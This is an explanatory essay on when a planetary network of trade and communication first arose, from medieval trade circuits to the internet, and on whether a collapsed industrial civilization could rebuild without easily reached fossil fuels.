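The sociologist Janet Abu-Lughod argued that a world system existed by the second half of the thirteenth century. *Discontinuities and Persistence* (Abu-Lughod, 1990) describes eight overlapping trade circuits that together stretched from north-western Europe to China. She identifies three core regions, in north-western Europe, the Middle East and China, and says that India and the East Indies may have formed a fourth. No single power dominated the system, partly because transport was too slow for anyone to control so large an area.

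Merchants in this system traded spices, silk and other valuable goods. A Florentine handbook of about 1340 put the overland journey from the Black Sea region to Beijing at roughly nine months, so a merchant who sent a letter could wait a year and a half for a reply. The system did not include the Americas or Australia, so it was not global.

It does show how a large network can break up. Trade peaked in the opening decades of the fourteenth century. Plague then spread along the trade routes and killed much of the population on the way. In 1368 rebels in China overthrew the Mongol dynasty, which had kept the land route across Central Asia open. Abu-Lughod knows of no record of a Genoese trader in China after 1340. China's rulers withdrew their navy after the early 1430s and let it rot in port. Only the southern route, by sea from India to Egypt and on to Venice, remained open to Europeans,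 and its merchants had a growing share of a shrinking trade. When Portuguese warships arrived around 1500, no fleet in the Indian Ocean was strong enough to stop them.

Abu-Lughod also mentions two earlier systems, one linking Mesopotamia with the Indus valley several thousand years before Christ and the other linking the western Mediterranean with the west coast of India around the start of the Christian era. By her count, people had built up long-distance trade three times before Columbus, over a wider area each time. Later merchants inherited routes, ports and ships from earlier ones, so these systems did not arise independently. Turchin, who models such waves of integration, thinks today's connectivity has precedents and that most people wrongly assume it has none, but he accepts that its breadth and depth since the Second World War are unrivalled.

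### Silver across the Pacific

The historians Dennis Flynn and Arturo Giráldez date the start of global trade to 1571, when Spain founded the city of Manila. They argue in *Born with a "Silver Spoon"* (1995) that all the important populated continents exchanged products continuously from then on. Spanish ships took silver from Acapulco in Mexico to Manila and returned with Chinese silk and porcelain. In most years only one or two ships made the crossing, which took about three months westward and four to six months eastward. The last of these galleons left Acapulco in 1815, according to the synopsis of Giráldez's *Age of Trade*.

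Silver went to China because it was worth twice as much there. Flynn and Giráldez estimate that about three-quarters of New World silver crossed the Atlantic and then continued towards China through Russia, the Middle East or the sea route around Africa. The Pacific route completed the network by joining the Americas directly to Asia. *Global Trade in the Sixteenth Century*, from Asia-Pacific in the Making of the Americas, describes Australia as the only continent then outside the network (Antarctica had no inhabitants). This trade is therefore the earliest good candidate for a planetary network that carries goods.

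Many of the people connected by early globalization had no choice. De Zwart and Flynn (2021), in *The Significance of Early Globalization*, report that about 280,000 enslaved Africans landed in the Americas in the sixteenth century, almost 2 million in the seventeenth and 6.5 million in the eighteenth.

The economists Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson reject the date of 1571. They define globalization as the integration of markets, which should bring the prices of the same product in different places closer together. In *When Did Globalization Begin?* (2000), they found no evidence that the world economy was integrated before Columbus's voyage of 1492 or Vasco da Gama's arrival in India in 1498, or that those voyages had the economic effect historians credit them with. They did find abundant evidence of a "globalization bang" in the nineteenth century, and later put its start in the 1820s.

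Flynn and Giráldez (2007) reply in *Born Again* that prices are too narrow a test. From the sixteenth century, crops, animals and diseases crossed the oceans and transformed whole regions, regardless of what happened to prices. They compare global connection to a child, which has to be born before it can grow up, and treat the price convergence of the 1820s as a later stage.

Prices also began to converge earlier than O'Rourke and Williamson thought, at least for some goods. De Zwart studied 16 products that made up more than 90 percent of the Dutch East India Company's trade between 1600 and 1800. The gap between Asian and Amsterdam prices narrowed for ten, widened for five and showed no clear trend for one. Tea, which the company bought in competitive markets, had almost the same price in both places by the end of the eighteenth century. Nutmeg remained much more expensive in Amsterdam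 because the company had a monopoly on it. Dutch ships carried nutmeg to Europe throughout this period, so a wide price gap does not prove that two places were unconnected.

Flynn and Giráldez used the phrase "born again" because the sixteenth-century voyages reconnected the Americas with the Old World, from which people had migrated during the last ice age. Some historians even date globalization to those migrations, according to World History Commons. The migrations gave distant peoples common ancestors, but a planetary network requires exchange, and nobody in ice-age Chile could have sent anything to Africa.

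### The telegraph

The first lasting telegraph connection across the Atlantic opened on 28 July 1866. An earlier cable had failed in 1858 after working for about three weeks. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) reports that steamships had taken 7 to 15 days to carry news between Britain and the United States, and that the 1866 cable cut the delay to one day.

Steinwender collected daily cotton prices in New York and Liverpool from a year before the telegraph connected them until a year after. The average gap between the two prices shrank and varied less, and exports rose. She estimates that narrowing the gap was equivalent to abolishing a tariff of about 7 percent, and that the telegraph brought gains worth 8 percent of the value of American cotton exports. When the cable temporarily broke down, the two markets became less integrated again, and merchants lost some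 of the benefits of the connection before recovering them within the same two years.

Telegraph lines reached every inhabited continent in the 1870s. The cable that Fleming used in 1902 ran across the Pacific from Canada to New Zealand and Australia, which already had a telegraph route through Asia, so it mainly completed a loop. A single break in a loop doesn't disconnect anyone. When a German cruiser cut the Pacific cable at Fanning Island in September 1914, Australians could still send telegrams to Canada the long way round.

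Almost no one used the telegraph regularly. In 1866 a message of up to twenty words across the Atlantic cost £20, several months' wages for a British farm labourer. Capacity was also small. According to *A Test Message on the Pacific Cable, 1902*, operators commonly achieved twenty words a minute on the longest section. At that speed, they could have sent at most 28,800 words in 24 hours, less than a short novel.

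### The internet and the choice of criterion

The internet can carry a message halfway around the world in a fraction of a second, and it reaches far more people than the telegraph did. Fewer than one person in a hundred used it in 1995. ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026) cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, showing that the share of people online was 15 percent in 2005, passed 25 percent in 2009 and passed 50 percent in 2019. It reached 76 percent in 2026, or 6.3 billion people, according to the agency's figures in IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026).

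About 2 billion people remain offline. In high-income countries 93 percent of people use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income ones. Most people who are offline live within reach of a mobile network, since only 3 percent of the world's population, about 250 million people, lacks at least a 3G signal. Price, skills and the lack of a suitable phone therefore keep more people offline than missing infrastructure does.

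The date of the first planetary network depends on which of these features is essential:

| What a network must do | Earliest date | System |
|---|---|---|
| Carry goods regularly between all heavily populated land masses | 1571 | Pacific silver trade |
| Bring prices together worldwide | 1820s, or earlier for some goods | Ocean shipping |
| Carry messages between all inhabited continents faster than ships | 1870s | Telegraph |
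| Keep operating around the world after any one cable in the main loop breaks | 1902 | Telegraph with the Pacific cable |
| Connect more than half of humanity | 2019 | Internet |
| Work as one computer | No agreed date | Parts of the internet |

None of the tests in the table was first met in 1995, the date Kelly gives. That year came after the first worldwide messages and long before most people were online.

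Shared computation is the criterion closest to what Kelly meant by the Machine, and the hardest to assign a date. American researchers linked their computer network to Norway and London in 1973, but mostly so that people could use distant machines one at a time. From 1999, the SETI@home project divided a search for radio signals from other civilizations among millions of home computers around the world. This was a single computation, although it used only a small part of the internet. If every connected device has to contribute to the same computation, the criterion has never been met. *Holos Rising* (2014), the Long Now Foundation's summary of a lecture by Kelly, gives his tally of one quintillion transistors, but counting components does not help to date shared computation, because the total would be the same if the computers were not connected.

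### How many links make one network

The random-graph model, which Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi developed around 1960, gives mathematicians a precise way to define when scattered links become a single network. The model has n nodes, and each pair has the same small chance of being linked, independently of the other pairs. Let c be the average number of links per node. Two nodes belong to the same component if a message can travel between them, directly or through other nodes. A component is "giant" if it contains at least a fixed share of the nodes, however large n is.

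To find that share, S:

1. A randomly chosen node has a chance S of being in the giant component.
2. It is outside only if none of its neighbours is inside.
3. The number of its neighbours inside follows a Poisson distribution with an average of cS, so the chance that there are none is exp(−cS).
4. The chance of being outside is also 1 − S, so S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation, and it is the only solution when c is 1 or less. When c is greater than 1, there is also a positive solution, which gives the size of the giant component. The threshold is 1 because, if every node that receives a message passes it to its neighbours, each one reaches about c new nodes. The message soon dies out if c is below 1 and can keep spreading if c is above 1.

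| Average links per node, c | Share of nodes in the giant component, S |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

In a random network of a million nodes with an average of c = 0.5 links per node, the largest connected component has only a few dozen members. Near the threshold of c = 1, a small increase in links makes the largest component much bigger, which may be why a network that is becoming connected can look like something new coming into existence.

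But the change can also happen in reverse. Removing a quarter of the links at random from a network with c = 2 lowers c to 1.5 and shrinks the giant component from 80 to 58 percent of the nodes. Removing half lowers c to 1, and the giant component disappears. Replacing the links restores it. In this model S depends only on how many links there are now, so a network can cross the threshold any number of times.

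The model gives Kelly some support on a different point, because a random graph almost never has two giant components at once. Suppose a network of a million nodes with c = 2 contained two separate groups of 100,000 nodes each. There are 10 billion possible links between the groups, each with a 2 in a million chance of existing, so we should expect about 20,000 links, and one is enough to join the groups. Two large networks can stay apart only if something blocks nearly every link between them. The oceans did this for thousands of years between the Americas and the Old World, and a determined government might do it today.

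Real networks differ from the model in several ways. Most links are short, because a cable to a neighbouring country costs less than one across an ocean. Links also fail in groups, because many cables run through the same narrow straits. The largest difference is that a few nodes, such as major exchange points, have far more links than the rest.

If nodes have different numbers of links but are otherwise connected at random, a giant component appears when the average of k² is more than twice the average of k, where k is a node's number of links. (In the original model the average of k² is c² + c, so this gives c > 1 again.) Suppose 990 of 1,000 nodes have one link each and the other 10, the hubs, have 50 each. The average number of links is 1.49, so the average of k² must exceed 2.98, and it is about 26. If ten nodes were removed at random, all the hubs would survive about nine times out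 of ten, but removing the ten hubs would leave no node with more than one link. Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási found the same contrast between random and targeted removal in 2000, using maps of the internet and the Web.

The model also leaves out people's reasons for joining. If half the users of a service lost their connections, the rest might leave because their friends had gone. To bring people back, engineers might then need to restore more links than the service had lost. Crossing back over the threshold could therefore be harder than the equation predicts, but still possible.

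### Losing and restoring links

World trade shrank in the Great Depression. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger used League of Nations figures to show that the monthly imports of 75 countries fell from about $3 billion in January 1929 to less than $1 billion in January 1933. Lower prices account for much of that fall, but the quantity of goods also dropped by more than a quarter. Demand collapsed, and governments raised tariffs on one another's goods.

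The Depression and the Second World War held trade back for a generation. Angus Maddison's estimates, adjusted for price changes, put the world's exports at 9 percent of its output in 1929, 5.5 percent in 1950 and 10.5 percent in 1973. After the war, governments lowered tariffs by agreement, and trade grew faster than output.

Whether this counts as a disconnection depends on the definition. Ships still sailed between all the populated continents in 1933, so the world stayed connected by Flynn and Giráldez's definition. By O'Rourke and Williamson's, it has globalized at least twice, because markets separated between the wars and then reintegrated. The random-graph model cannot settle the question because it includes only whether a link exists, not how much passes along it. Under either definition, the postwar growth was a recovery, because traders began with the ports, ships and trading partners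 that had survived.

Governments have also cut communication links deliberately. On the first day of its war with Germany in August 1914, Britain sent a ship to cut Germany's cables in the English Channel, and the Germans had to rely on radio and other countries' cables. On 29 September 2025, Taliban officials shut down the internet and most telephone service throughout Afghanistan. More than 40 million people lost contact with the outside world for about 48 hours, banks could not make payments, and airlines cancelled flights. On 8 January 2026, during large protests, Iran's government cut off nearly all of the country's roughly 90 million people, most of them for more than two weeks.

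Both shutdowns were severe for the people affected but barely changed the size of the global network, because Afghanistan and Iran together have less than 2 percent of the world's population. It is also hard to block every link. In Iran, some people stayed online through smuggled terminals for Starlink, the American satellite service.

Cables break far more often than governments shut down the internet across whole countries. The cable industry counts between 150 and 200 faults a year, mostly from fishing gear and anchors. In September 2025, damage to cables in the Red Sea near Jeddah slowed the internet in India, Pakistan and the Gulf, but traffic continued by longer routes. On 31 December 2025, Finnish police seized a cargo ship that they suspected of damaging a cable between Helsinki and Tallinn. Other cables carried the damaged cable's traffic. The internet has many more loops than the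 telegraph had in 1902, so a single cut is unlikely to divide it.

Some governments keep their people on a partly separate network even when the cables work. Most North Koreans who can go online see only a domestic network. China's filters block many foreign services, although its companies exchange data with the rest of the world. In 2025 Russian authorities repeatedly switched off mobile internet in many regions, citing Ukrainian drones, and began letting a list of approved Russian services work during the outages. Cables link Russia and China to other countries, but people there cannot communicate with everyone the cables connect.

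Suppose two blocs went further and cut every link between them. Each would have a large network, but neither network would cover most inhabited parts of the Earth, so the world would have no planetary network until someone rejoined them. Rejoining them would literally link the planet a second time. It would also be a recovery, because engineers on both sides would have learned from the first linking.

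### One continuing machine or several

Historians of trade disagree about whether a network that shrinks and grows again is still the same one. Abu-Lughod sets out three positions, including her own. Immanuel Wallerstein thought the only world system began in the sixteenth century, Abu-Lughod saw several systems in succession, and Andre Gunder Frank and Barry Gills saw a single system that has been evolving for 5,000 years. She thinks none of these is the right answer. Local trade between Cairo and Venice continued for centuries while its place in world trade changed completely, so a historian can truthfully emphasize either the continuity or the break.

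Kelly takes continuity much further. In his essay *Only One Machine*, he argues that all life is one life, because every living thing continues the divisions of a cell that lived 4 billion years ago. He sees the same unity in tools. A knife carves the handle of an axe, the axe shapes the beam of a blacksmith's bellows, and the forge makes the plough that feeds a city. Modern tools are just as interdependent, and he writes that there would be no modern pharmaceuticals without computers. *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind* (Cooperman, 2023) quotes his conclusion that all these inventions form "a single system".

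The history of networks partly supports Kelly. Each planetary network used the one before it. Telegraph companies insulated their undersea cables with gutta-percha, a tree sap that merchant ships brought from Southeast Asia, and early internet users dialled in over telephone lines. None of the breaks was complete, either. The sea route through Egypt outlasted the plague, and ships crossed every ocean during the Depression. Even when a society gives up a technology, people elsewhere usually keep it. The Technium describes how Japan retreated from making complex firearms for two centuries before foreign pressure brought them back, and calls such retreats "exceedingly rare". If no collapse ever destroys the whole system, people will never have to build a second one from nothing. This is a better argument for a single birth than anything in Kelly's 2005 essay.

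However, if all tools belong to one continuing machine, that machine was born with the first stone tools, over 3 million years ago, and Netscape's share sale came late in its history. Kelly could reply that the parts became a single computer only in 1995, but he would then need a criterion for that change, and continuity between tools doesn't provide one. He also confuses descent with connection in his comparison with life. People in the Americas inherited stone tools from Asia but began smelting and writing on their own, so some parts of the single web he describes began separately.

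The writer Venkatesh Rao divides the same history into successive "world machines", his name for the arrangements that determine how the whole world works for a long period. Rao (2026), in *The Divergence Machine*, gives each machine about 400 years of construction, 400 years of stable operation and 100 to 200 years of decline. At any time one is growing, one is mature and one is declining:

| World machine | Construction | Full operation | What it does, according to Rao |
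|---|---|---|---|
| Modernity | 1200–1600 | 1600–2000 | Imposes common standards from a few centres of power |
| Divergence | 1600–2000 | From 2000 | Produces variety and lets people go separate ways |
| Liveness | Just beginning | Not yet | Makes the planet behave like a living thing |

In *AI in World Machine Theory*, Rao (2026) holds that the newest machine could begin only because artificial intelligence had arrived, and that it may mature in much less than 400 years. He assigns much longer lives to older machines: over 100,000 years in the Palaeolithic, at least 15,000 in the Neolithic and about 4,000 in the Bronze Age.

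The scheme's main strength is that its machines overlap. Kelly has to choose between one machine and a break, whereas Rao can explain how a new arrangement grows out of an old one that is still running. He writes that the divergence machine relies on what modernity built without trying to preserve or destroy it. The internet fits this description well, since states and large telephone companies laid much of its infrastructure and their customers used it to publish things that no central authority had chosen. The overlap could also explain why 1571, the 1870s and 1995 can all look like the start of the modern world, since each may mark a different stage in a different machine.

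But Rao's dates do not come from measurements of trade or communication, and they fit some of the evidence badly. Between about 1300 and 1520, Abu-Lughod's system peaked, lost its land route because of the plague and the fall of the Mongols, and gave way to Portuguese sea power. On Rao's chart, all of this happens while a single machine is being built. He warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously, and in *The World Machines Project* he says that the scheme is a way of organizing reading, not a theory of history.

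Rao also asks whether "world machine" means anything when the links between regions are weak, and offers the Bronze Age as a test case. Tin is scarce, and bronze smiths often got it from thousands of kilometres away. That trade might have been enough to make many societies into one machine, or they might have been separate river-valley civilizations that did some trading. The World Machines Project's *What is a World Machine?* still lists the necessary and sufficient conditions as an open question. Without those conditions, nobody can count past world machines or test whether another is due.

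## Whether a lost industrial civilization could arise again

The breaks in world trade and in the cable network were temporary because the industry behind them survived somewhere. If industry disappeared everywhere, the first attempt might have used up the materials needed for another. The British astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964) that this would happen on every inhabited planet. He was answering people who said that another intelligent species would take over if humans failed. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*, he called industrial development "a one-shot affair" because no species could "make the long climb from primitive conditions to high-level technology" once the coal, oil and high-grade ores were gone.

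Unlike Kelly, Hoyle gives a reason for his claim, and it is a kind of pre-emption. Just as early life pulled up the ladder by filling the air with oxygen, industry would destroy what it had needed to begin. His argument rests on four premises:

- Nobody can build an industrial society without easily reached coal, oil and rich ores.
- The first industrial society uses these up before it fails.
- No other source of energy or metal can take their place.
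- Nature does not renew them in time for anyone to try again.

The American geophysicist M. King Hubbert had already described the use of fossil fuels as a single episode. In 1949 he plotted it on a scale of thousands of years, where it looks like a narrow spike between long periods of almost no use. He reasoned that production starts at zero and must end at zero, and that the area under the curve cannot exceed the amount in the ground, so burning the same total twice as fast makes it last half as long.

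Fossil fuel production can peak more than once. Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970, and it did in 1970. But drillers later learned to extract oil by fracturing rock, and by 2018 production had passed the 1970 record. Hubbert also drew a different conclusion from Hoyle's. He expected nuclear power to replace fossil fuels, so he thought industry would outlast them.

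### How much coal is left

Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a handbook for rebuilding civilization, told 80,000 Hours that people had extracted all the easily accessible oil, so survivors would have to develop differently from their ancestors. Coal is more plentiful. Luisa Rodriguez, who drafted a study of recovery under Dartnell's supervision in 2019 and 2020, points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. People could dig its coal without advanced equipment because it is a surface mine.

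The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same mine as an example in *The Precipice* (2020) and says it has about 1.7 billion tons of coal left. British miners dug up very roughly 2 billion tons between 1700 and 1850, so this one mine could have supplied most of the coal for the first industrial revolution. But coal in Wyoming would be little use to survivors in Africa or Europe until someone could transport it in bulk, and the early British coal trade relied on rivers and the sea.

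John Halstead's report *Climate change and longtermism* estimates that the world's recoverable fossil fuels contain between 1 and 3 trillion tonnes of carbon, which is the most people could burn in the worst case for the climate. This figure includes oil, gas and deep coal that only an advanced industry can extract, so it is an upper limit on what survivors could reach when starting again.

Hoyle's claim that the fuel will be gone is therefore false for coal at present, but continued mining could make it true. The world now mines about 9 billion tonnes of coal a year, so it matches Britain's output from 1700 to 1850 in less than three months. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that people should stop burning fossil fuels partly so that survivors of a collapse could use them to industrialize again. Clover (2022), reviewing the book, thinks many readers would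 find this reason absurd or at least too abstract. The reason is easier to take seriously if Hoyle was right that industry cannot start without fossil fuels.

Industrial societies burn far more coal than they need to industrialize. People have burned well over 300 billion tonnes so far, more than 150 times as much as Britain had mined by 1850. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery or perhaps a few, but is much less sure there are enough for many. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilization could cause its own collapse. A civilization that recovers in this sense may collapse again, and the next survivors will have less coal. The number of chances to industrialize may therefore be more than one but still small.

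### Metals in the ruins

Unlike coal, which can be burned only once, iron and copper can be reused. Ord argues that people who worry about depletion overlook what has already been extracted. Buildings, vehicles and machines contain at least two tonnes of iron for every living person. If nine-tenths of the population died, there would be at least twenty tonnes for each survivor. Copper ore often contains less than 1 percent copper, whereas the wire in an abandoned building's electric cables is nearly pure copper.

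These supplies would decay at different rates. Rodriguez estimates that reinforced concrete would last several hundred years and some iron and steel objects thousands. Survivors could still recover iron from rust, which is a compound of iron and oxygen, like the ore that miners dig today. This would take more heat than melting down a car door, but they would not have to find a rich deposit.

Sulphur is a harder case. Chemists use it to make sulphuric acid, which goes into fertilizers, batteries and explosives. People have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could get it by roasting pyrite (fool's gold), a common mineral, but Rodriguez notes that this requires more chemistry. They would therefore need a difficult method at a stage when their ancestors had an easy one. Depletion of this kind would delay recovery but not prevent it.

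### Heat and power without coal

Supporting an average American takes about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, which is a constant supply of about ten kilowatts, or roughly what 14 horses could provide working day and night. Survivors could manage on much less at first, but they would still need intense heat to make steel, brick and cement. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight can raise steam but cannot easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace. Dartnell concludes, in a passage reprinted in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, that there are few good ways to get such heat without burning something, though it need not be a fossil fuel.

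Dartnell also asks whether anyone without cheap coal would get the chance to test early steam engines. The first ones wasted nearly all their fuel and were practical mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing. Engineers then had decades to improve them. Dartnell only raised the question, though a blog that copied this passage headed it *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016). Survivors who had seen an efficient engine, or a drawing of one, might be able to skip the wasteful stage.

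Charcoal is the most obvious substitute for coal, because people can make it wherever trees grow. Rodriguez says that it burns hotter and cleaner than coal, and that coal replaced it largely because coal was easier to get. Lall (2015) names Brazil as the answer in the title of *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, and Brazilian ironworks still smelt a good deal of iron with charcoal from eucalyptus plantations. American ironworks relied mainly on charcoal until the 1850s.

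Replacing coal with charcoal is difficult because it takes so much land. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal used in England and Wales would have taken about 11 million acres of woodland in 1800, a third of the country, and 48 million acres by 1850, one and a half times the country's area. Charcoal could therefore have supported the beginning of British industry, but not its growth after 1800. A small population in a large forested region would be less constrained by land. *Irrecoverable collapse* accepts that industry could not restart along its original path and leaves open whether charcoal could replace coal.

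Water can supply power without any fuel. Arkwright's early mills ran on it, and in 1905 a Norwegian factory began making fertilizer with electric arcs powered by a waterfall. Similar arcs can melt scrap steel. Rodriguez adds that researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and that civilians in the Bosnian War built floating generators from car parts. A recovery without coal might go like this:

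1. People melt scrap metal over charcoal and cast it into tools and machine parts. One machinist built an entire metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.
2. They wind copper wire from the ruins into generators and turn these with water or wind.
3. They use the electricity to make steel, fertilizer and other chemicals.
4. They build the more precise factories that can make solar panels or nuclear fuel.

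People have carried out each of these steps, but only in a world that also had coal and oil, so nobody has gone through the whole sequence without them.

Hoyle himself came to believe that fossil fuels had a substitute. Hoyle (1977) argued that nuclear fission was the only energy source then able to meet society's needs, and that the technology to use sun, wind or waves on a large enough scale did not exist. That technology now exists. Fission and solar power show that an established industrial society can replace fossil fuels, but not that a society can become industrial without them. In 2022, MacAskill wrote that civilization would recover unless people had used up all the fossil fuels. He said that the only other detailed treatment he knew was Dartnell (2015), *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?*, and that it found recovery without them difficult. The evidence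 suggests that it would be difficult, which is a much weaker claim than Hoyle's.

### What survivors would know

Human survivors would start with a great deal of information, unlike the species Hoyle imagined, which started from primitive conditions. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, of which about 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books could last for centuries in the dry regions. Survivors would also find engines and generators to take apart.

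Examples and books don't always preserve a skill. Rodriguez cites islanders in Vanuatu who lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave their island. She also notes that Europeans mostly stopped making concrete after Rome fell and did not master it again until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. The Roman architect Vitruvius had described how to mix lime with volcanic ash, and medieval scribes copied his text for centuries while hardly anyone built with concrete. This weakens Rodriguez's view that modern people are safer because they have books. Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes the remark that aqueducts are "worthless without a society around them" to maintain them. A manual is also worthless if nobody has the materials, customers or spare labour to use it.

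A planetary network might return before the rest of industry. The telegraph met the earlier definition of such a network in the 1870s, without computers or electronics. Prisoners in the Second World War made radio receivers from razor blades, pencils and scavenged wire. In 1921 American amateurs sent a signal to Scotland with a transmitter they built themselves. Its vacuum tubes were harder to make than a razor-blade receiver, but far easier than a microchip. Survivors with copper wire and some electricity could exchange messages between continents long before they could make a smartphone.

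Rodriguez also estimated how long recovery would take if people went back to hunting and gathering. Her calculation has three parts:

1. She treats the start of industry as a random event with an average waiting time of τ years after farming begins. The chance that it has happened by year t is 1 − exp(−t/τ).
2. Her best guess for τ is 10,000 years, which puts 90 percent of imagined re-runs of history between about 500 and 30,000 years. Her pessimistic figure is 90,000 years, which would make it only about 10 percent likely that industry would start as soon as it did.
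3. She assumes that surviving objects and knowledge would speed recovery up by a factor of roughly 3 to 90. This gives 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the worse one.

She then asks whether a natural disaster would wipe people out first. She estimates the risk at one in 870,000 a year, based on how long the human genus has lasted, which adds up to less than 4 percent over 33,000 years. She therefore puts the chance of recovery between 97 and 99.99 percent.

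These odds cannot refute Hoyle, because the calculation assumes that industry will return if people survive long enough. The waiting time is also a guess based on one industrial revolution. Rodriguez warned when she posted the draft that parts of it were probably wrong. She had come to think permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

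### Kemp's case for a harder fall

In *Goliath's Curse*, the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp (2025) studies collapse using a database of more than 300 states from the past 5,000 years. He uses "societal collapse" only when several power structures, such as a government, an economy and a population, break down together, quickly and for a long time. He finds that many ordinary people were better off after past collapses, but he is pessimistic about the next one. He compares civilization to a badly designed ladder whose lower rungs disappear as people climb, so that a fall from low down does little harm but one from higher up may be fatal (Irish Times, 2025).

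Many people have lost the older ways of living that they could have fallen back on after a collapse. Around 90 percent of people in the Roman Empire were rural farmers who could feed themselves without the emperor. More than half of the world's people now live in towns, and many farmers depend on fuel and machines from elsewhere. Jehn (2025), in *The People's History of Collapse*, a summary of Kemp's book, adds that many factories keep less than a month's supply of critical parts. When floods closed factories in Thailand in 2011, others on several continents soon had to stop. Nuclear weapons and a damaged climate could also make a modern collapse far deadlier than an ancient one.

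According to a description of Kemp's book *Goliath's curse*, a future collapse "will likely be global, swift and irreversible". Kemp's account of how tightly people depend on one another supports "global" and "swift" fairly well. "Irreversible" needs a separate argument, because a society that collapses quickly may still be possible to rebuild. His historical data cannot settle whether a global collapse would be irreversible, since no past collapse was global.

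Newer statistical work with Kemp's database measures how states end, not how industry returns. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp described a study led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer, which found that states became more likely to fail during roughly their first 200 years and then stayed at high risk. If a rebuilt civilization also tends to fail, this matters for how many times people could try to reindustrialize, but the study does not estimate their chance of succeeding.

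Kemp's comparison of Rome with Cahokia shows how much the aftermath of collapse can differ. Cahokia was a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people on the Mississippi around AD 1050 to 1100. Half of them left within about fifty years, and people later abandoned the whole surrounding region. The city never revived, and Kemp notes that local peoples kept no stories about it, as though they had chosen to forget. Rome also shrank, from about a million people to 30,000, but people never left it entirely and later rulers imitated it. The large American city of St Louis now stands across the river from Cahokia's mounds, but its builders brought their methods from Europe and did not revive the old city.

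### What people lost in Greece and Roman Britain

The best-documented losses are smaller than the fall of a whole civilization, but they show how a technology can disappear. Palace officials in Mycenaean Greece kept accounts on clay in a script called Linear B, which may have been used by only a few dozen scribes at each palace. When the palaces burned around 1200 BC, the scribes had no more accounts to keep, and people on the Greek mainland stopped writing.

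Greeks began writing again some 400 to 450 years after they lost Linear B, using a different script. They adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, traders from what is now Lebanon, and used several letters for consonants that Greek lacked to write vowels instead. Linear B had been forgotten so completely that nobody could read it until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. Greek-speakers on Cyprus had kept using a related script, so even this loss of writing was regional.

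Britain suffered the most severe losses in the western Roman Empire. Kemp imagines a woman born there in AD 360, in a prosperous market town with coins, soldiers and bathhouses. By sixty, she would be living in a country with no large towns and no currency. Specialized workshops had made most of the pottery and sold it over long distances. Jehn points out that people in such an economy depended on goods from elsewhere, so when the trade ended, whole regions had to change what they produced and how. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that Britain's economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans arrived.

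| What people lost | Approximate gap | Help from outside or from the past |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in mainland Greece | 400 to 450 years | Phoenician letters |
| Regular use of coins in Britain | 200 years | Coins from Gaul |
| Wheel-made pottery in eastern England | 300 years | Methods from across the North Sea |
| Window glass in northern England | 250 years | Glassmakers from Gaul |
| Concrete building in western Europe | More than 1,000 years | Roman texts and ruins |

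According to the monk Bede, glassmaking returned to Britain in about 675, when the abbot Benedict Biscop was building a monastery in Northumbria and sent to Gaul for glassmakers because nobody in Britain knew the craft. They glazed his windows and taught local people their methods. Concrete took much longer to return, but its revival also relied on earlier knowledge. In the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton tested mortars for a lighthouse and chose one that contained volcanic ash from Italy, much as Vitruvius had recommended.

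Kemp reports that people grew taller and had healthier teeth and bones after the western Roman Empire fell, and he attributes this partly to lower taxes and more varied diets. A reader's comment under Jehn's summary cites a 2019 study by Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, who found that Romans' diets had improved and attribute their short stature mainly to disease in crowded, well-connected towns. Whichever explanation is right, survivors who live better without an old system have less reason to rebuild it.

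### Why lost technologies usually come back from somewhere

All the returns in the table were recoveries rather than independent origins, because people had help from foreign experts, surviving texts or other examples. A lost technology could originate independently a second time only if everyone who knew it forgot it and people then reinvented it without old books, ruins or neighbours to learn from. That has seldom been possible, because most collapses affected only part of the connected world. Phoenicians kept writing after the Greek palaces burned, and the eastern Roman Empire lasted about a thousand years longer than the western one.

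A technology is less likely to be lost if several independent societies use it. Suppose that ten societies use a technology and each has an even chance of losing it over some period. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten lose it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If all ten would lose it in the same disaster, the chance is one in two. Closer links between societies help people restore a lost skill after a local disaster, but they can also spread a local failure widely. Jehn notes that modern failed states usually get a new government within a few years, partly because other countries help to stabilize them. After a global collapse, no other country would be able to help.

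Hoyle denied that anyone could reach high technology again, so a recovery would refute him even if the builders relied on old manuals.

### Another species, millions of years later

Hoyle was writing about a successor species, which probably could not learn from human books, since they would have rotted and it could not read them anyway. Its industry would therefore arise independently, or very nearly so. The species would also have to evolve the intelligence and the hands, or something like them, to use fire and metal. The unresolved dispute about hard steps, discussed earlier, bears on how likely that is.

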